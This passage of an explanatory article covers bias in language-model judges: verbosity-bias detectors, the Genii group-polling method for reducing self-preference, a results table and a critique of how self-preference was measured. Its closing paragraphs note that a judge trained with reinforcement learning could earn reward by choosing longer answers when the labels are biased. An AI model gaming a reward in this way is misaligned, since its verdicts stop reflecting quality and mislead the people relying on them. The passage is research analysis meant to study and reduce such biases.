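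The 8B detector's 37-point gain on verbosity shrank to one or two points, and the detector made some judges worse, including Llama 3.1-405B, which fell from 80.7% to 74.1% on JudgeBench. The 14B detector kept a useful part of its benefit. On factual questions, it raised Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy from 71.2% to 88.2%, although it had been trained on verbosity using only mathematics.

The larger detector therefore transfers to new subjects to some extent. These tests cover only biases included in its training, so they don't show whether it could also detect self-preference or a bias toward Markdown.

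### Learning from a group of models

*Mitigating Judgment Preference Bias in Large Language Models through Group-Based Polling* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Genii, a method that requires neither a teacher's verdicts nor human labels. Unlike a panel, which combines verdicts once its members have given them, Genii uses the group to change each member's weights. The paper appeared in the findings of the ACL conference in July 2026, but its judges date from 2024.

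Every model in the group answers the same question several times. A program turns the answers into embeddings and measures how similar each answer is to those of the other models:

S = average over the other models of cos( embedding of this answer, embedding of the other model's answer )

The answer with the highest S becomes the preferred example, and the one with the lowest S becomes the rejected example. All the models then train on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, the method that Barzdukas and colleagues compared with steering. The models learn to write answers closer to the group's consensus, in the hope that their judgments will also move closer to it, even though they are never trained on judging.

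The researchers measured self-preference by the harmful propensity described earlier, which is how often a judge chooses its own wrong answer over another model's correct one. The table shows the average harmful propensity over three sets of factual questions and the average accuracy over five sets of judging tasks. All figures are percentages.

| Group | Judge | Accuracy | Chooses its own wrong answer |
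|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Llama 3.1-8B | 49.7 → 49.5 | 4.7 → 2.6 |
| Mixed | Gemma 2 9B | 60.5 → 64.2 | 39.8 → 34.7 |
| Mixed | Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6 → 66.7 | 65.5 → 50.6 |
| Qwen only | Qwen2.5-3B | 53.3 → 53.2 | 35.9 → 18.6 |
| Qwen only | Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6 → 64.2 | 65.5 → 35.0 |
| Qwen only | Qwen2.5-14B | 68.9 → 70.8 | 38.3 → 36.1 |

After training, the average fell for every judge, but Qwen2.5-14B chose its own wrong answers more often on TriviaQA (31.1%, up from 21.4%).

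The polling probably did not cause most of the improvement in Qwen2.5-7B. When the researchers picked the preferred and rejected answers at random, the model's propensity in the mixed group still fell from 65.5% to 54.0%, about three quarters of the full effect. Random pairs made Gemma's bias worse, so the polling seems to have mattered for that model.

The way self-preference was measured may explain why even random training helped Qwen. The "own" answers in the test came from the models before training. Any training that changes how a model writes makes its old answers less familiar to it, and the trained models did assign lower probability to their old wrong answers. A judge could therefore stop favouring its old style and start favouring its new one. Ruling this out would require testing the trained judge on answers it wrote after training.

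Self-preference could also become a preference for the group, because a model trained towards the consensus may favour any answer that resembles it, including answers from other members. In the Qwen-only group, which had the largest reductions, this would be a preference for its own model family. The consensus also has a typical length, so a group of wordy models could teach its members to prefer wordy answers. Liu, Xu and colleagues tested neither family preference nor length.

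Reinforcement learning is another way to train a judge without copying a teacher's explanations. The judge writes its own reasoning and gets a reward when its verdict matches a known label. This removes one way for the judge to pick up a teacher's preferences, but the labels can still be biased. If the longer answer wins in most of the labelled pairs, the judge can earn rewards by choosing the longer answer.

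The Genii experiments offer some indirect evidence about judges trained with reinforcement learning, because they include models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason that way. The distilled Llama 3.1-8B judged more accurately than the ordinary version (60.4% against 49.7%). The distilled Qwen2.5-7B was less accurate than the ordinary version (57.3% against 63.6%) and chose its own wrong answers almost as often (62.5% against 65.5%). These models had learned to reason in general rather than to judge, so a model rewarded for its verdicts might behave differently.
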